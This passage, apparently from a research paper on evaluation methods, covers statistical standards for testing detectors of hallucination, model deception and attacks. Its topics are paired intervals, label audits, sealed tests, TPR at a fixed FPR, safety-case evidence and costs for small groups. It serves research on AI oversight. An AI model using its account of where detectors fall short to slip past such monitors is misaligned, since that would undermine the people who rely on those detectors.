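| A text-only judge and answer length as baselines | A probe that mainly detects long answers or telling words | Proposed here |
| A sealed final test, opened once | Scores that rose through repeated feedback | Bean and colleagues for held-out items; proposed here for opening it once |
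| Results on whole datasets left out of training | A probe that recognises the source of a prompt | Fomin; Chen and colleagues suggest it for future work |
| TPR at a stated FPR | A high AUC with few attacks caught | Tehabsim and colleagues |
| An audit of the labels | Labels that share a detector's mistakes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science; Santilli and colleagues |
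| Every method's score for each test example | A faulty threshold, or an interval that nobody can check | Proposed here; Kapoor and colleagues ask for data and code |

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends repeating training with at least ten seeds, or 30 for a small effect. Changing only the seed is pointless for a regularised linear probe, so a paper that tests one should redraw the training data instead. The conference checklist attached to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) requires authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture, so readers would know whether the seed or the training data was varied.

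A paper can disclose its tuning briefly. Cooney and colleagues tried three wordings of the question in their DYL probe and published the balanced accuracy of each on every model. Readers can see that the original wording had the best median and that the differences were small and inconsistent.

A paper should include a text-only judge among its baselines because one is inexpensive to run and hard to beat. On the TRIVIA+ benchmark, an untrained judge had an F1 of 0.694, compared with 0.663 for a fine-tuned detector. The fine-tuned detector did better on the RAGTruth benchmark, with 0.671 to the judge's 0.617.

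Chen and colleagues also tested detectors against labels from a language model, which matched the human labels 74.9% of the time. A detector that gave a judge three worked examples had an F1 of 0.929 against the model's labels and 0.692 against the human ones, a difference of 0.24 that came from mistakes the detector and the labeling model shared.

Human labels need checking too. After two rounds of training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were individually right about 77% of the time, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. An audit should therefore have at least two people read each example. It should also state which sources of error its interval covers. *Telling FIBS* gives an interval of 0.57% to 0.99% for its share of wrong labels, but that interval leaves out mistakes by the language model that checked the labels.

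A sealed test works best with a registered rule for what will count as success. For example, *CleanScore* (2026), which audits benchmarks for leaked questions, registered its rule for making a claim and simulated how often the rule would detect leaks of different sizes. It also repeated four control experiments with three new training seeds each and listed all 16 runs.

Authors should release scores with the paper instead of promising to share them on request. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 medical papers whose authors had promised to share data, 93% of whom did not. Released records also help the authors. While preparing *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the researchers found that two of their figures did not reproduce, and replaced them with recomputed ones that anyone can check against the released logs.

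### Rare cases, few models and hidden beliefs

Alignment researchers often have very few confirmed positives. With 20 real cases of deception and 2,000 honest responses, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.054. A detector that catches all 20 could still miss up to 14% of such cases, at 95% confidence. Researchers with so few real cases can train the detector on lies that models were instructed to tell and save every real case for the test.

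The number of models tested also limits what a paper can claim. If a paper claims that a probe works better on language models in general, each model counts as one observation. A new probe that wins on all five models tested has a two-sided p-value of 0.06 on a sign test, and it would need to win on all of six to get below 0.05. Six models from one developer are weaker evidence than six from different developers. A paper that tests only two models should limit its claim to those two and name them.

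Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so a deception paper should state its labelling rule in the claim, for example "detects false answers that the model was told to give". It should also rescore the detectors under a second reasonable rule and report the gain under each. This would take little work when the scores already exist, and would show whether the ranking depends on a disputed definition.

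The risk of false assurance also affects how much evidence a developer should want before switching detectors. Suppose that switching to a worse detector does c times as much harm as failing to switch to a better one, when the difference in performance is similar in both cases. The developer should then switch only if the probability that the new detector is better exceeds c/(c + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful and 95% if the wrong switch is 19 times as harmful. Bowyer and colleagues note that a Bayesian analysis, unlike a p-value, gives this kind of probability directly.

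### Exploratory papers and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If it relies on a detector, it needs much stronger evidence than a paper that introduces an idea:

| | Exploratory paper | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The method looks promising on named data | This detector, at this threshold, catches enough cases in this deployment |
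| Main result | The gain over a tuned baseline, with its interval | The lower limit of the TPR, at an FPR measured on real traffic |
| Choices | The number of variants tried | A registered plan, with no changes after the sealed test |
| Test data | Public data is fine if the paper discloses reuse | Sealed data, including unfamiliar datasets and attackers who adapt |
| Labels | A small audit | A full audit, and the result under the least favourable reasonable labels |
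| Checking | Released scores | An independent group that runs the detector itself |

A lead over other detectors adds almost nothing to a safety case, because the best available detector may still miss most attacks. The test sample has to support a claim about the detector's own catch rate. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 95% of a kind of attack, a developer needs 59 independent attacks with no misses, or 93 with one miss. Fifty-nine rewordings of one attack would not be enough, because they are not independent.

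### A lead of 0.02, from start to finish

Suppose a research group has a new hallucination probe with an AUC of 0.87, and an older probe scores 0.85 on the same 400 answers. Half of the answers are hallucinated, and each answers a different question. The group used validation data to choose among 40 settings for the new probe, but ran the old one with its default settings. The correlation between the two AUCs is 0.8. The results and costs below are invented, but the intervals follow from the formulas given earlier.

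| Check | Cost | Sentence the paper may then write |
|---|---|---|
| Paired interval | Minutes | "The new probe's AUC was 0.020 higher (95% interval −0.003 to 0.043)." |
| The same 40 settings for the old probe | Minutes, on stored activations | "After equal tuning, the lead was 0.012 (−0.011 to 0.035)." |
| Twenty new data splits | One hour | "The new probe led on 16 of 20 splits of the same data." |
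| Length and a text-only judge | $2, at half a cent per answer | "The probe clearly beat answer length (AUC 0.61). Its lead of 0.03 over a judge was within sampling error (−0.01 to 0.07)." |
| Label audit, two readers for 100 answers | 10 hours | "Readers rejected 9 of 100 labels (5% to 16%)." |
| TPR at 5% FPR | Minutes | "The new probe caught 96 of 200 hallucinations and the old one 90 (p = 0.4)." |
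| Five datasets, each left out in turn | One day | "On unfamiliar datasets, the average lead was 0.014 (−0.005 to 0.033)." |
| Sealed test with 3,000 new answers | 150 hours of labelling | "On new answers from the same source, the lead was 0.011 (0.003 to 0.019)." |
| Release of all scores | One hour | "Readers can recompute every figure from the released scores." |

After the first check, the paper can't make the usual claim that "our probe outperforms the previous best". Giving both probes the same tuning raises the old probe's score to 0.858, which reduces the lead by 0.008. The 20 splits don't narrow the confidence interval because they reuse the same answers.

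The label audit found nine errors, too few to show whether they favour one probe. If they do, the lead could be an artefact. The group reports the TPR at 5% FPR because a threshold at 1% would depend on only two of the 200 correct answers.

An exploratory paper could skip the sealed test. Everything else takes about two and a half working days. An accurate summary would then be that the new probe may be slightly better than the old one, but the data are also compatible with no improvement. This result is still worth publishing if the method is new or takes less compute to run.

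A developer can use the same numbers to decide whether to switch probes. If there is no prior reason to favour either probe, a lead of 0.012 with a standard error of 0.0117 means the new one has about an 85% probability of being better on answers like these. Switching then makes sense if a wrong switch would do less than about five and a half times as much harm as a missed improvement.

To confirm a true gain of 0.012 with 80% power, the group needs about 1,500 answers of each class, which is why the sealed test has 3,000. The sealed result supports calling the detector better, but only on answers from the same source. The interval for unfamiliar datasets includes zero, so there isn't enough evidence to claim that the improvement carries over to them. A gain of 0.011 may also be too small to matter to anyone who runs the detector.

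### Cost, speed and small research groups

In the worked example, labels account for nearly all of the cost of these checks, and the other checks mostly reuse activations and scores that the group already has. Fine-tuned detectors are more expensive to check, because ten training runs of a large model can exceed a small group's budget. A group that can't afford ten runs can train three times, report all three scores, and avoid claims about differences that training variance could explain.

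If answers vary from run to run, scoring several answers to each question can sometimes replace labelling more questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Repeated scoring doesn't help with a probe run on fixed text, since it gives the same text the same score every time.

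Researchers who worry that the norms will slow down exploration can still try 500 probes in a week without registering anything, as long as they report how many they tried and don't present the best probe's score as confirmed. The norms delay only groups that want to claim a better detector, and a false claim also wastes time, because other groups build on it or try to beat it.

The objection about large laboratories is stronger. A company can easily label 3,000 answers and test on its private traffic. A small group with an equally good idea may have to publish an interval that includes zero, and reviewers may reject the paper because of it.

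Small groups can pool their evidence. If five groups each tested the same two probes on a different set of 400 answers and found an average lead of 0.012, the combined interval would run from 0.002 to 0.022. This only works if groups publish all their intervals, including those that contain zero, so reviewers would have to accept inconclusive results. Releasing a detector's scores also helps, because a group without powerful hardware can then compare its own detector with the published one on the same examples.

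Sharing a sealed test would further reduce the work for each research group. In July 2026, NIST opened a programme that tests volunteers' models on data they can't see, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first tasks concern image analysis, but a similar service for detectors would let a small group obtain a sealed result without collecting the data itself. The organisers would have to replace the data from time to time and limit how often each group could submit.

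Reporting habits can change quickly when conferences ask. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included code and data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes the checklist that the organisers introduced the next year, which also covered data splits and the ranges of settings searched. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the share then rose above 75%, although providing the materials was optional. Other changes in the field may have contributed, and sharing code is easier than labelling 3,000 answers.
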